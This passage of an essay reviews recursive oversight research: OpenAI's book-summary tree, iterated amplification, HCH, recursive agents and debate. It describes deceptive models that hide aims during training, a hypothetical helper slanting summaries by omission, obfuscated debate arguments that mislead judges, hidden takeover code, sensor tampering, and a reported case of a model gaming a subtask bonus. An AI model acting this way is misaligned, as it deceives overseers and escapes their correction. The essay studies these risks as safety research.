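Zhang and colleagues mostly used existing models. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 filtered runs by a larger one, and the smaller model's scores improved by a median of 28%. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to split tasks. The model can hand a subtask to a new copy of itself, which can do the same. The copies share parameters, so training improves the model at both setting subtasks and solving them.

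Each copy receives the reward

R = s + λ · (average s of its direct children),

where s measures success on a copy's own task and λ sets the size of a bonus for giving out subtasks that succeed. With λ = 0.4, a copy that solves its task and has three of its four children succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The bonus uses the average for a reason. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful children instead, the model learned to launch many easy and unnecessary subtasks, and its success on the main task eventually collapsed. Under that rule, twenty trivial subtasks would earn a bonus of 8, far more than the 1 point for solving the actual task.

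The researchers compared recursive models with single models trained on the same tasks:

| Task | Single model | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting items from recipes, all levels | 73% | 96% |
| Crafting items from recipes, hardest level | 20% | 88% |
| Questions about long game transcripts (average score) | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| Research questions on the web | 24% | 40% |

The research questions come closest to what the book system lacked, because they form chains in which one answer determines the next question. The model ran only 1.6% of its subtasks in parallel, which made it slow. On questions that both models solved, the recursive one took about 18 times as long.

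On the transcripts, which run to at least 55,000 tokens, the trained model nearly always split the text into chunks once and gave each chunk to a copy, much like the lowest level of the book tree. Dividing by length can therefore be sensible when the whole text matters. Unlike in the book tree, the model could give each copy instructions on what to look for. Such guidance also produced the improvement in OpenAI's trial with NarrativeQA.

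These tasks are easier to split than many real ones. In most of them, a subtask is a smaller version of the main task. Gandhi and colleagues left open how well the method works when subtasks are of quite different kinds.

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a separate reward for the split. Delegations earn nothing if the whole task fails. If it succeeds, each delegation earns the fraction of the tree's leaf tasks that lie beneath it. In a tree with eight leaves, delegating a subtask that leads to six of them earns 0.75, and delegating a single leaf earns 0.125. This rewards the model for delegating substantial work, but it is a crude measure of a good split, because the formula would give the full 1.0 to a model that passed its entire task to a single copy.

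The reward raised the average success rate from 60.3% to 65.1% in a text game that requires coordination, with the largest gains on the hardest levels. It made no clear difference in the crafting game (74.8% without the reward, 74.3% with it). The best earlier method, by Gandhi and colleagues, reached 51.9% in the coordination game and 68.9% in the crafting game. Both games are synthetic, and the model had only 4 billion parameters.

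### Who judges the pieces

In the book project, a program chose the pieces and people judged individual ones. In the newer systems, the model chooses the pieces itself, without people judging them during training.

| System | What chooses the split | What judges the pieces in training |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed program | People, on a sample of the pieces |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model, in code | Nothing separate; training uses filtered runs or checkable final answers |
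| Gandhi and colleagues | The model, trained to do so | A program, or GPT-5-mini |
| Lyu and colleagues | The model, with a separate reward for the split | The model itself, using criteria it learned to write from outside checks |

Judging each subtask separately still helps, though the judgments don't have to come from humans. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded every copy based on the final answer instead of its own subtask, success in the crafting game fell from 89% to 79%.

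Lyu and colleagues had the model do most of the judging. Before a copy starts work, its parent writes a weighted list of criteria for success, and the same model later scores the work against them. To train the model to write better criteria, the researchers have it attempt the same subtask several times, use an outside check to see which attempts succeeded, and reward criteria that rank the successes above the failures. In the text game, this cut calls to an outside judge, another language model, from about 148,000 to 36,000. Without this training, using the model's own criteria worked no better than the earlier method. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could still become less accurate measures of success where outside checks are scarcer or less reliable.

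All three newer systems learned on tasks whose final answers a program or an answer key can check, such as whether an item has been crafted. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that have no such check, such as summarizing a novel, where training has to rely on judgments of the pieces instead. The newer results are good evidence that models can learn to split tasks, but they don't show whether models can learn this from human judgments of the pieces alone.

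A split that helps a model may also produce pieces that a person can't judge. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a project that published a position paper in 2025, proposes training a model to split hard tasks into subtasks that a weaker model can carry out and that a person, or a model of roughly human ability, must be able to judge reliably. The model would also be rewarded when its split leads to a correct final answer. The project has published a research plan but no results. One of its central questions is whether a model that behaves well on every subtask will also produce a trustworthy answer to the whole task.

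## No single model was trained to do the whole task

Iterated amplification splits tasks only during training. Afterwards, the model X answers a question in one step, without a tree of subquestions. Even during training, Christiano and colleagues never build the whole tree. Each training example comes from a single split, because copies of X already answer the subquestions directly.

OpenAI's model has to build a tree of summaries each time it summarizes a book, because no model was trained to go straight from the book to the final summary. For an average novel, it writes 224 summaries.

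### What distillation does

In the wildcard puzzle from 2018, H splits a pattern by filling its first blank with 0 and then with 1. Without distillation, a pattern with six blanks would require 64 separate look-ups. Once X can handle five blanks in one step, H needs only two answers from X to solve the six-blank pattern.

Distillation makes the trained model efficient to run and a stronger helper in the next round. According to Christiano and colleagues, running their decompositions directly as a recursive program would have been inefficient on all five puzzles.

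The helper changes throughout training, which could make the process unstable. Christiano and colleagues therefore averaged X's parameters over about 1,000 training batches and used the average as the helper instead of the newest version of X.

X can also learn its own way of solving the task. A distilled book model would take the whole novel as input, so it might connect a clue in chapter 3 with its explanation in chapter 30. But it would learn from summaries produced by the tree, which would rarely contain such connections, so training might not reward the model for making them.

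### The two reasons for leaving it out

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for not distilling the tree into a single model. That model would have needed a very large context window, which would have complicated the project. Distillation also would not have saved much computation, because most of the computation happens in the leaf tasks.

The context window was an obstacle, since an average training book has about 120,000 tokens, almost 60 times as many as GPT-3 could read at once. But the researchers could have tried distillation on a smaller scale. For example, they could have split a 1,500-token passage into three parts, had the model summarize each part and merge the summaries, and then trained it to write the merged summary directly from the passage. The passage and a 192-token summary would have fit in GPT-3's window. The experiment would have shown how much accuracy the model loses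 when it learns to skip a level.

The argument about computation is roughly right, since any model has to read the book, but it somewhat understates the possible saving because leaf tasks fill much of their window with earlier summaries. If all 224 tasks used the full window, the model would process about 459,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of the book. But reading the book in one go would not cut the computation to a quarter, because in standard language models the computation needed to relate each token to the others grows with the square of the input's length.

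More importantly, this argument covers only the resources needed to use the finished system, while distillation is also supposed to produce a better helper. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to move from single novels to a ten-novel series. A distilled model could have treated each novel as a leaf task, so a labeler judging a summary of the series would have read ten summaries, each from a model given the whole book. Without distillation, the system would first have had to write 2,240 summaries, and the mistakes in them would have carried over into later summaries.

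Books are also unusually easy to handle without distillation, because the tree covers each passage once and the work grows in proportion to the book's length. In the wildcard puzzle, each additional blank doubles the work. The project could leave out distillation without losing much, but for the same reason it was a poor test of whether iterated amplification can work without distillation.

### The part of the loop that was present

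The project did carry out part of the iterated amplification loop. Better leaf summaries gave labelers and the model better inputs at height 1, and the retrained model generated the summary trees for the next round. In this sense, each new model replaced the previous one as the helper.

The book model could get better at its small steps, but it never learned to do a larger piece of work in one step. At the end of the project, it could still take in only a page or two of new text, or about a dozen summaries, at a time. In the 2018 puzzles, by contrast, the model X learned to take larger and larger steps.

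### Why the method has to be competitive

An oversight method is competitive if it produces systems about as capable and affordable as those developers could build without it. If it isn't, developers have a strong reason to use something else. Christiano expected the book method to produce worse summaries than fine-tuning a model end to end.

This gap is tolerable for books, because a developer who wants better summaries can pay people to read whole novels. But some tasks are too large for anyone to judge. Christiano warned that developers without a good way to split such tasks would have to fall back on proxies they can measure end to end. For example, if a plan is too complex for a person to judge beforehand, they might ask whether it got a high reward when carried out. That would bring back the problem with proxies that iterated amplification was meant to avoid.

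Distillation would have made summarization more efficient. The book model has to write its leaf summaries in order, since each one depends on earlier ones, while a distilled model would write a single summary. Distillation probably would not have improved quality right away, since in the 2018 puzzles X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. Improvements in quality have to come from the next round, in which a person works with the improved X, and the book project never reached that round.

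### Comparing whole-book reading with merging

By the time models could read a whole book at once, researchers mostly used the book method without its training or labelers, prompting existing models to summarize chunks and merge the results. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for testing summaries of particular aspects of a book, still includes this method, with chunks of around 2,048 tokens. It also includes a variant in which the model revises one running summary after each chunk.

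Three studies from 2025 allow a comparison between processing a text in parts and reading it whole. Ou and Lapata's work on adding source passages used recent novels and included a single-pass baseline. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used texts of 128,000 tokens. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested a summarization system developed at CJ Corporation on books and film scripts. Higher scores are better on all the measures below, but scores can't be compared across measures.

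| Study | Texts | Model | Whole text at once | Split and merged | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and Lapata | 194 recent books | Llama 3.1 70B | 35.2 | 42.2 | PRISMA |
| Ou and Lapata | 194 recent books | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 37.8 | PRISMA |
| Xu and colleagues | Long English texts | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.19 | 0.28 | ROUGE |
| Xu and colleagues | Long English texts | GPT-4o mini | 0.13 | 0.15 | ROUGE |
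| Kim and Kim | 17 books from BookSum | Mistral Large | 46.4 | 70.7 | BERTScore |
| Kim and Kim | 50 film scripts | Mistral Large | 54.8 | 63.9 | BERTScore |

Splitting did better in every comparison, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The largest difference, on BookSum, is the least reliable. Kim and Kim took their baseline scores from earlier studies, and the books averaged almost 159,000 tokens, so the single-pass model had to work from truncated text. Their system also did more than split and merge. It first rewrote dialogue as description, then summarized groups of eight scenes, and then compressed the result repeatedly until it was close to a target length.

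The film scripts are a fairer test because they averaged only about 40,000 tokens. A version without the dialogue step scored 63.9, and adding that step raised the score to 65.7. The version without it still adjusted the length of its summaries, which may explain part of its advantage.

In Ou and Lapata's results, merging seems to have helped the models include what human summarizers considered important, without making their statements more accurate. PRISMA breaks a summary and a human-written reference into single facts, then checks how many facts in each are supported by the other. With the larger model, merging scored 7 points higher on PRISMA than reading the book at once. Both methods scored about 58 on AlignScore, which compares a summary with the book itself. With the smaller model, reading the book at once scored higher on AlignScore, at 60.7 against 55.8.

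A small manual check gave similar results. Ou and Lapata reviewed the claims in several summaries of one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*, and found 60.0% correct when the model had read the book at once and 59.1% when it had merged summaries. The figure was 72.7% with important sentences from the source added at each merge. The single-pass model had a slight disadvantage throughout the study because the books averaged 133,000 tokens and the researchers cut off anything beyond the 128,000-token limit.

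### When splitting a text helps

Xu and colleagues explain such results with three kinds of loss. They compare a system's score with the score of an ideal answer and write the ratio as a product:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model).

The first factor is the best score anyone could reach from perfect notes on each chunk, relative to the ideal answer. It is low when splitting the text loses information, for example when nobody could tell from a chapter alone that a clue in it was important. ρ(merging) measures how well the merging model uses perfect notes, relative to the best possible merging. If a summary says a character died and later describes them as alive, this stage may have failed. ρ(model) is the score with the notes the models actually wrote, relative to the score with perfect notes. If the factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the system gets about 65% of the ideal score.

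A model that reads everything at once avoids the losses from splitting and merging, but it may become confused by the length of the text. Xu and colleagues prove that if this confusion grows faster than linearly with length, while the loss per chunk stays bounded, then splitting works better beyond some length. The proof doesn't establish what that length is, and with a better model it can be longer than a novel.

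The tested models got much worse on long inputs. One task was to find a number by its rank in a long list, such as the second smallest. GPT-4o was right 67% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 33% with 128,000. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, reached 55% on the longest lists when it worked in chunks of 4,000 tokens. To find the second smallest number, each copy of the model had to be instructed to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk. If the copies had returned only the smallest, the correct answer could have been lost before the merge.

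Splitting the text did not help when the answer depended on relationships across the whole text. In one task, the models had to identify a speaker whose name the researchers had hidden in a long dialogue. Llama 3.1 70B was right 18% of the time with the whole dialogue and between 4% and 17% when the dialogue was split into chunks.

Chunk size made a large difference for summaries. The table gives the best result for each model. Llama beat its single-pass score at five of the seven chunk sizes, and GPT-4o mini did so at three. At 1,000 tokens, the size closest to OpenAI's passages of about 600, both models did worse than when they read everything at once. The comparison with the book tree is loose, because here one model merged all the chunk summaries in a single step. Still, the results suggest that GPT-3's short context window limited OpenAI to smaller pieces than would have been best for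 later models.

### Newer models that read whole novels

Newer models have much longer context windows. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can each read more than 500,000 tokens, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models summarized 150 public-domain novels, averaging 147,000 tokens. They received the full text in half of the runs and only the title and author in the other half. The researchers then used another language model to match each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described, and compared the results with summaries from Wikipedia.

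The human summaries skipped 22% of the chapters. The nine models skipped an average of 27% when they had the full text and 42% when they had only the title. GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, even with its title-only summaries included. Its summaries were about a fifth longer than the human ones, which made it easier to cover more chapters.

Most of the models gave too much space to the endings, especially when they had the full text. OpenAI's labelers, by contrast, had complained that summaries from the tree focused too much on the early parts of a book. The books and models differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it makes sense to expect different distortions from the two methods.

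Hicke and colleagues also examined attention in one of the smaller models, Qwen 3.5 9B, as it summarized four novels. They checked whether the model attended most to a chapter described in the sentence it was writing. It did so for 86% or 95% of sentences, depending on the prompt, when summarizing *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, but for only 25% or 33% when summarizing *Rookwood*, which has 51. A model that cannot find the relevant chapter in a long book may still benefit from receiving one part at a time.

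This experiment didn't test splitting the books, so it can't show whether splitting still helps the best models. The 2025 studies can't settle Christiano's prediction either, because he compared the book method with a model fine-tuned on whole books, while those studies prompted models without training them for the task. The studies do show that a longer context window was not enough to make reading whole books work better than splitting them. But much of the advantage of splitting came from the models' weakness with long texts, so it should shrink as models get better at reading them.

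A longer context window also doesn't help the people who have to judge the results. In 2024, the technology site The Decoder reported on FABLES, a dataset for which people checked 3,158 claims from AI-written summaries of 26 books. Ou and Lapata put the cost of such checking at $200 to $250 per book, for about 10 hours of work in addition to reading it. Labelers may therefore still need lower-level summaries or other help, even when the model can summarize the book without them.

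### Distilling the tree with a longer context window

OpenAI's first reason for leaving out distillation no longer applies with current models. Once people had trained the tree level by level, it could summarize many thousands of novels, and a long-context model could be trained on those final summaries to produce them directly from the books. Neither step would require further work from labelers.

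The main uncertainty is whether the new model would learn the tree's mistakes. If the tree often confuses characters, the model could learn to confuse them too. But it would also have the full text, and mistakes that follow no consistent pattern are harder to learn than correct statements. People who had read the books could compare its summaries with those from the tree and from a model fine-tuned on human summaries. They could then use the new model as a helper and see whether their judgments improved, which would be the second round that the book project lacked.

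Ou and Lapata's method takes a small step in this direction. They trained a program to select important sentences, using summaries by Llama 3.1 70B as examples of what to look for. But each example covered a single chunk of 8,000 tokens, so the program did not learn to replace any of the merging.

### Loops with an outside check

The loop of amplification and distillation has worked best where success can be measured by an external standard, such as the rules of Go for AlphaGo Zero.

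The recursive systems built by Gandhi and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues contain part of this loop, since training improves both the helpers and the model that calls them. But their training signal ultimately comes from outside checks rather than people's judgments of the pieces, and both systems still split tasks when used.

A similar loop for book summaries would have no final score to correct its errors. If labelers approved a misleading summary at one level, distillation would train the next model to produce such summaries directly. That model would then help the labelers judge the next round of summaries.

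## The safety claims the experiment could not test

In a training loop without an outside check, people must be able to trust each model to help them train the next one. Christiano argued that iterated amplification could achieve this, with each round of training passing safety on to the next. The book project tested parts of the training procedure but very little of this argument.

### The argument for a safe model

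*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* illustrates the argument with a personal assistant. A person, H, trains a first model to imitate how H would answer emails and arrange meetings. H then has one copy of the model schedule a client's meetings, another order lunch and a third balance the budget, and the next model learns from the team's decisions. For the final model to be safe, three things must hold:

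- H is trustworthy, and so is a model that closely imitates H.
- A team made up of H and trustworthy helpers is trustworthy.
- Distillation passes on the team's judgment without losing part of it or introducing new aims.

Cotra lists a further premise about ability, that at least some people could solve any solvable problem given unlimited time and enough assistants as intelligent as themselves.

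Iterated amplification is meant to avoid a trade-off between safety and capability. A model that only imitates people is safer because it stays within the range of human behavior, but this also limits what it can do. Training a model on rewards for results lets it find strategies no person would think of, but it pursues whatever the reward measures. Amplification would instead exceed human ability through a long series of small imitations.

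Each step has to be very reliable, however. Christiano pointed out in 2017 that the chance of a harmful failure could grow exponentially from round to round. Suppose a helper gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of questions, H relies on ten answers each time, and a single harmful answer corrupts the result. About 1% of the team's answers are then harmful. If each new model fails as often as the team it learns from, about 10% of the team's answers are harmful after a second round and 63% after a third. The team therefore has to catch failures as well as avoid adding new ones.

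"Trustworthy" is also too vague a property to pass on exactly. In *Corrigibility*, a post from June 2017, Christiano proposed a target that tolerates more error. A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps people stay informed about its behavior, correct its mistakes and remain in control of it. It does not need to understand perfectly what its users want. Even a rough understanding includes their wish for it to improve, so the system helps them improve it. Small errors would then tend to shrink over time. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. But he conceded that a model that has to learn corrigibility from examples could still fail in situations unlike those examples.

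### Humans Consulting HCH

If every round went perfectly, the final model would answer questions as an enormous group of people would. Christiano named this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In his definition, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

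Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano on related methods, explained on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that each round of training adds a level to the tree, until a single model represents the whole tree.

In 2016 Christiano considered HCH the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he saw many problems with it. He did not know whether such a system would be as capable as the AI it was built from, or whether it would still reflect the person's judgment. He also expected these two goals to conflict, since a cautious person who ignores surprising suggestions is safer but benefits less from the helpers.

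He guessed that the system would probably fall short of what the underlying AI could do if its models were trained to predict what the person would say, but probably not if they were trained to maximize the person's approval. The imitation variant has the clearer safety argument, but OpenAI's best book models came from training on approval.

### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger used four criteria to assess 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, including several forms of amplification. The table gives his assessment of the form closest to the original, in which the model imitates a person who has the model's help.

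| Criterion | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would a model that fully met the training objective be safe? | Whether HCH is safe |
| Inner alignment | Does training produce a model that is really trying to meet that objective? | Whether an overseer can detect deception |
| Training competitiveness | Could a leading developer afford the training without losing its lead? | Whether imitation teaches efficiently enough, and whether models can pass the safety checks |
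| Performance competitiveness | Could the finished system do what people want from advanced AI? | Whether people can split every task they cannot solve directly |

Hubinger's hope for outer alignment rests on HCH consisting entirely of people, whose behavior the designers can influence. But people make mistakes, and some could act badly on purpose. Ideas could also spread through the tree because they are persuasive, whether or not they are true. On performance, he says that if hard problems need sudden insight, for example, and a tree of people working on small pieces cannot reproduce it, the system will be too weak to replace its competitors.

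Inner alignment is a separate problem because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Hubinger especially worries about a deceptive model, which behaves well during training in order to pursue some other aim later. His version of amplification therefore adds regular inspections, in which a person helped by an earlier model examines the new one with tools that show some of its internal workings and tries to provoke it into harmful behavior. These inspections have to start early and happen often, because a deceptive model may learn to hide its deception.

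Detecting deception directly may be too hard, so Hubinger suggests checking for myopia, a simpler property that rules deception out. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, regardless of the answer's consequences. It therefore has no reason to mislead now to gain an advantage later.

The overseer is always at least as capable as the team that the model learns to imitate. The model can still surpass that team if it finds a more compact way to do the same work, and Hubinger thinks it must do so for training to be affordable. Even a stronger overseer might fail to detect a deceptive model if the inspection tools aren't good enough.

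### What the book project could show about each premise

The project relied on the assumption that the starting person was trustworthy. The labelers' intentions mattered little for summarizing books. The difficulty was agreeing on a standard, since even people who had read the same book sometimes disagreed about which summary was better. Disagreements about values, such as those over which economic policy to adopt, would be much harder to settle with instructions.

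The project bears on whether a person with helpers makes good judgments, but only when the helpers are honest but fallible. A deceptive helper could do much more damage. To make a character look bad, it could leave one kind act out of each of thirty leaf summaries. Each omission would look like a reasonable way to save space, and a labeler who read only those summaries would approve a final summary that calls the character cruel. Wu and colleagues did not train a model to do anything like this, so their results do not show how often labelers would notice.

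Their training also gave the model little reason to try, because no reward passed from one summary to another. This resembles the myopia that Hubinger wants, but rewarding a model this way does not guarantee that it becomes myopic, and the researchers did not examine what the model had learned to aim for.

Another risk arises when a person relies on the model being trained for help with judging. Christiano noted that training could settle into a pattern where the model manipulates the person's judgments and those judgments then reward manipulation. He suggested that the person should sometimes judge without help, or with help from an older model. The book project did both for practical reasons. People judged without help at the leaves of the tree and with help from an older model higher up. Nothing in the project pushed the model toward manipulation, so the lack of any sign of it does not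 show that these precautions work.

The experiment barely tested the third premise, that distillation preserves trustworthiness, because no model learned to do the work of the whole tree. The closest evidence is that models trained on only the first subtree also performed well at levels where labelers had never judged their work. But the new tasks were still summaries of narrative prose, and the researchers measured only quality. A deceptive model would also do good work on such tasks. To test the safety claim, researchers would have to check whether a model's behavior changes when it is unsupervised or could gain by misbehaving.

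Finally, the model was much worse than people at summarizing books, and people could always read the books themselves. The experiment therefore never created the situation iterated amplification is designed for, in which people must depend on a model for judgments they could not reach without it.

### Learning from a model weaker than people

Christiano acknowledged this problem in a discussion of the project, writing that it is hard to practice overseeing superhuman systems while existing ones are worse than people in most respects. For alignment research, he would have preferred to split up the longest texts the model could handle at once, but with GPT-3 these were only a few pages, too short for splitting them to be interesting.

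He still expected researchers to learn something from such experiments about how errors spread through recursive supervision and what happens when models stand in for a large group of people. The book project supports this, since errors built up without any deception. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but labelers would still judge each summary only against the summaries below it.

A failure with a weak, honest helper is more informative than a success. If labelers can't judge well with clumsy but honest summaries, there is little reason to expect them to do better with skillful and misleading ones. But judging well with honest summaries is only weak evidence that they could do so with misleading ones.

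Researchers can also create the gap in ability that the experiment lacked by using a weaker judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model replaces the human judge, to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one on problems with checkable answers. The paper lists important differences between this setup and human oversight of superhuman AI. In particular, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion or flattery when no objective answer exists.

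Skilled people can also play the part of the stronger system. Barnes and Christiano did this and found a problem that does not depend on advanced AI.

### Obfuscated arguments

Their experiments concerned debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the systems cannot always write out their full reasoning, because a version that a person can check may be far too long to produce, even if the model reached its answer in few steps. The debaters therefore split the argument into parts and follow only one path, until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. This works if an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument.

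In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this kind of argument obfuscated.

A small version of their illustration uses the number 8,633. Quick tests can prove that a number has smaller factors without finding them, so both debaters can know that 8,633 is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and supports this with 91 statements, that 2 does not divide it, that 3 does not divide it, and so on up to 92. If all of these were true, the number would be prime. Only the statement about 89 is false, since 8,633 is 89 × 97. A judge who checks one statement at random has a 1.1% chance of finding the error.

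The honest debater can check all 91 statements. The same argument for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a cryptography challenge, would have more than 10³⁰⁰ statements. The honest debater knows that one of them is false but would have to factor the number to say which.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this exact case to cause trouble, because an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. Their concern came from people's debates in ordinary language about physics questions, such as one about an iceberg. For every question they studied, they could build a dishonest argument that they saw no way to distinguish from an honest one. The debater chooses a relevant claim that would be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions,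 the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. Two honest arguments already had about 30 steps with less than half written out. To decide for the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step. If each step in a 60-step argument has an independent 1% chance of error, there is a 45% chance of at least one error. A judge who checks a few steps and finds no mistake has therefore learned little about the whole argument.

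Earlier theoretical results were more encouraging, showing that a judge with limited time could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But those results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. For realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if it contains many.

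They thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification. When H combines subanswers, the conclusion may depend on thousands of answers further down the tree. One error can make the conclusion false even if nearly all of those answers are correct, and any answer H checks will probably look fine. Distillation would then teach the next model the false conclusion. The model might even have learned from experience that the conclusion is wrong, but have no argument that would let H find the mistake.

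Book summaries are largely free of this problem because the tree of summaries is small enough to search and a summary's quality rarely depends on a single detail. The project was therefore unlikely to reveal obfuscated arguments, even if the model had tried to produce them.

### Replies based on robust arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim reached. The prover earns rewards for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities.

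In the example with 8,633, the estimator would give each of the 91 statements a 1 in 91 chance of being false. A prover who does not know the factors will almost always pick a true statement, for which the estimate is off by only about 1%. The reward is then tiny, so the estimator wins without finding the error.

The main theorem covers honest and dishonest provers. Let d be the number of levels at which the argument splits, and let ρ measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. An honest prover has an expected payoff of at least

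1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the average payoff to

(share of correct answers)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. Apart from η, a prover who answers 60% of questions correctly thus earns at most 60% of what an honest one can expect.

These guarantees require several assumptions, including that the honest prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favorable, one mistake among them is enough,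 so ρ is 50.

The number of subclaims at each level, q, also has to be small, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³𐞥, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. High precision also requires more computation, which grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest payoff is only 1/256, and η has to be smaller than that. If a true claim has no stable argument, the honest prover may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, since the method cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Their original theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which they corrected in a revision dated July 2026.

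*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler method for the same class of problems. One debater splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors or challenges a subclaim picked at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. In the drug example, if the majority claim is false, at least a quarter of the supposedly favorable studies must be misreported, so a random pick has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one.

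Over three levels, the chance of following a false claim all the way down is at least 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of doing so at least once, even if each claim split into 99 subclaims and the tree had 970,299 claims at the bottom. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 result holds only on average.

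Li and colleagues also prove that any method that can only ask people for judgments, with no further information about how they judge, needs on the order of ρᵈ queries, so no such method can do substantially better. This is a serious restriction for arguments in which every step must be true, like the one about factors, because ρ then equals the number of subclaims and the method saves nothing over checking the whole tree.

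Both results also assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and both concern debate, where, unlike in amplification, an opponent is rewarded for finding flaws. They still suggest that designers of amplification should prefer ways of splitting a question that would give the same answer even if a few subanswers were wrong.

Christiano later wrote that he did not expect debate or iterated amplification to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. But he saw little evidence yet that such arguments would be a practical problem for systems only modestly better than people.

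### A different argument for recursive reward modeling

In the same discussion, Christiano explained that Leike's safety argument for recursive reward modeling differs from the one for iterated amplification. Leike's argument depends on whether teams of weaker systems can defend against a stronger one, and it does not require HCH to be good.

For example, a capable model might write a program with a hidden way to take control of the computer it runs on. A person then examines the program with help from other models. If such a trick is easier to find than to hide, the person can reward the model accurately, even if no tree of people could have written the program. If hiding is easier, the reward will favor programs with well-hidden tricks, no matter how wise the person is.

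The approaches also tend to judge different things. The human feedback that Leike and colleagues wanted to learn from can take into account what happened after the model acted, while Christiano was more interested in judging a proposed action before anyone carries it out. Judging beforehand can make a system less competitive, because the model may learn things about the consequences that the person does not know. Judging results avoids that loss, but a powerful system could then get the highest reward by taking control of the sensors or computers that measure its success. Christiano considered neither problem serious for the systems of the time, but expected the danger of a takeover to become large eventually.

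The book project could not help researchers choose between these approaches. Summarizing a book involves no actions beyond writing the text, so a labeler who reads the summary has seen the whole result.

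## Why OpenAI did not continue the work

OpenAI never published a direct sequel to the book project, and none of the researchers seems to have said publicly why. When the paper came out in September 2021, Wu and colleagues still hoped to address some of its open questions in future work. OpenAI mentioned the project several times in later descriptions of its alignment research but did not announce a decision to end it. The researchers explained why they started the project and what they would have done differently. The rest of the explanation has to be inferred from changes in the team and the work it did next.

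### A first experiment in recursive oversight

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader found the project more interesting for capabilities than for alignment, and had assumed it was done for the usual reasons people do capabilities research. Christiano replied that the team had mainly wanted a first experiment in recursive oversight, in which people supervise a large task by judging its parts with help from models. He thought most concrete plans for overseeing powerful models would need something like this.

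The reader's objection is partly right. The tree let GPT-3 summarize texts far longer than it could read at once, which is useful even to someone with no interest in oversight. Christiano agreed that applying such a model to books was more about capabilities than alignment, although it raised many of the same questions. The disappointing results of full-tree training also support the objection, because the project extended what the model could do without showing that human judgments near the top of the tree helped.

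Christiano later thought the team should probably have started with more complicated ways of splitting the task instead of a simple baseline. That is a reason to change the project rather than end it. Wu and colleagues likewise asked whether a model could learn to split hard real-world tasks, and which tasks are hard to split. They also asked whether people could give feedback more efficiently than by choosing between two outputs, and how else models could help people express their preferences about large tasks.

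When OpenAI announced the book model, the only future direction it named was finding better ways to help people evaluate models. The team pursued that direction in its next oversight experiment and set aside the questions about splitting tasks.

### Christiano's doubts about the method

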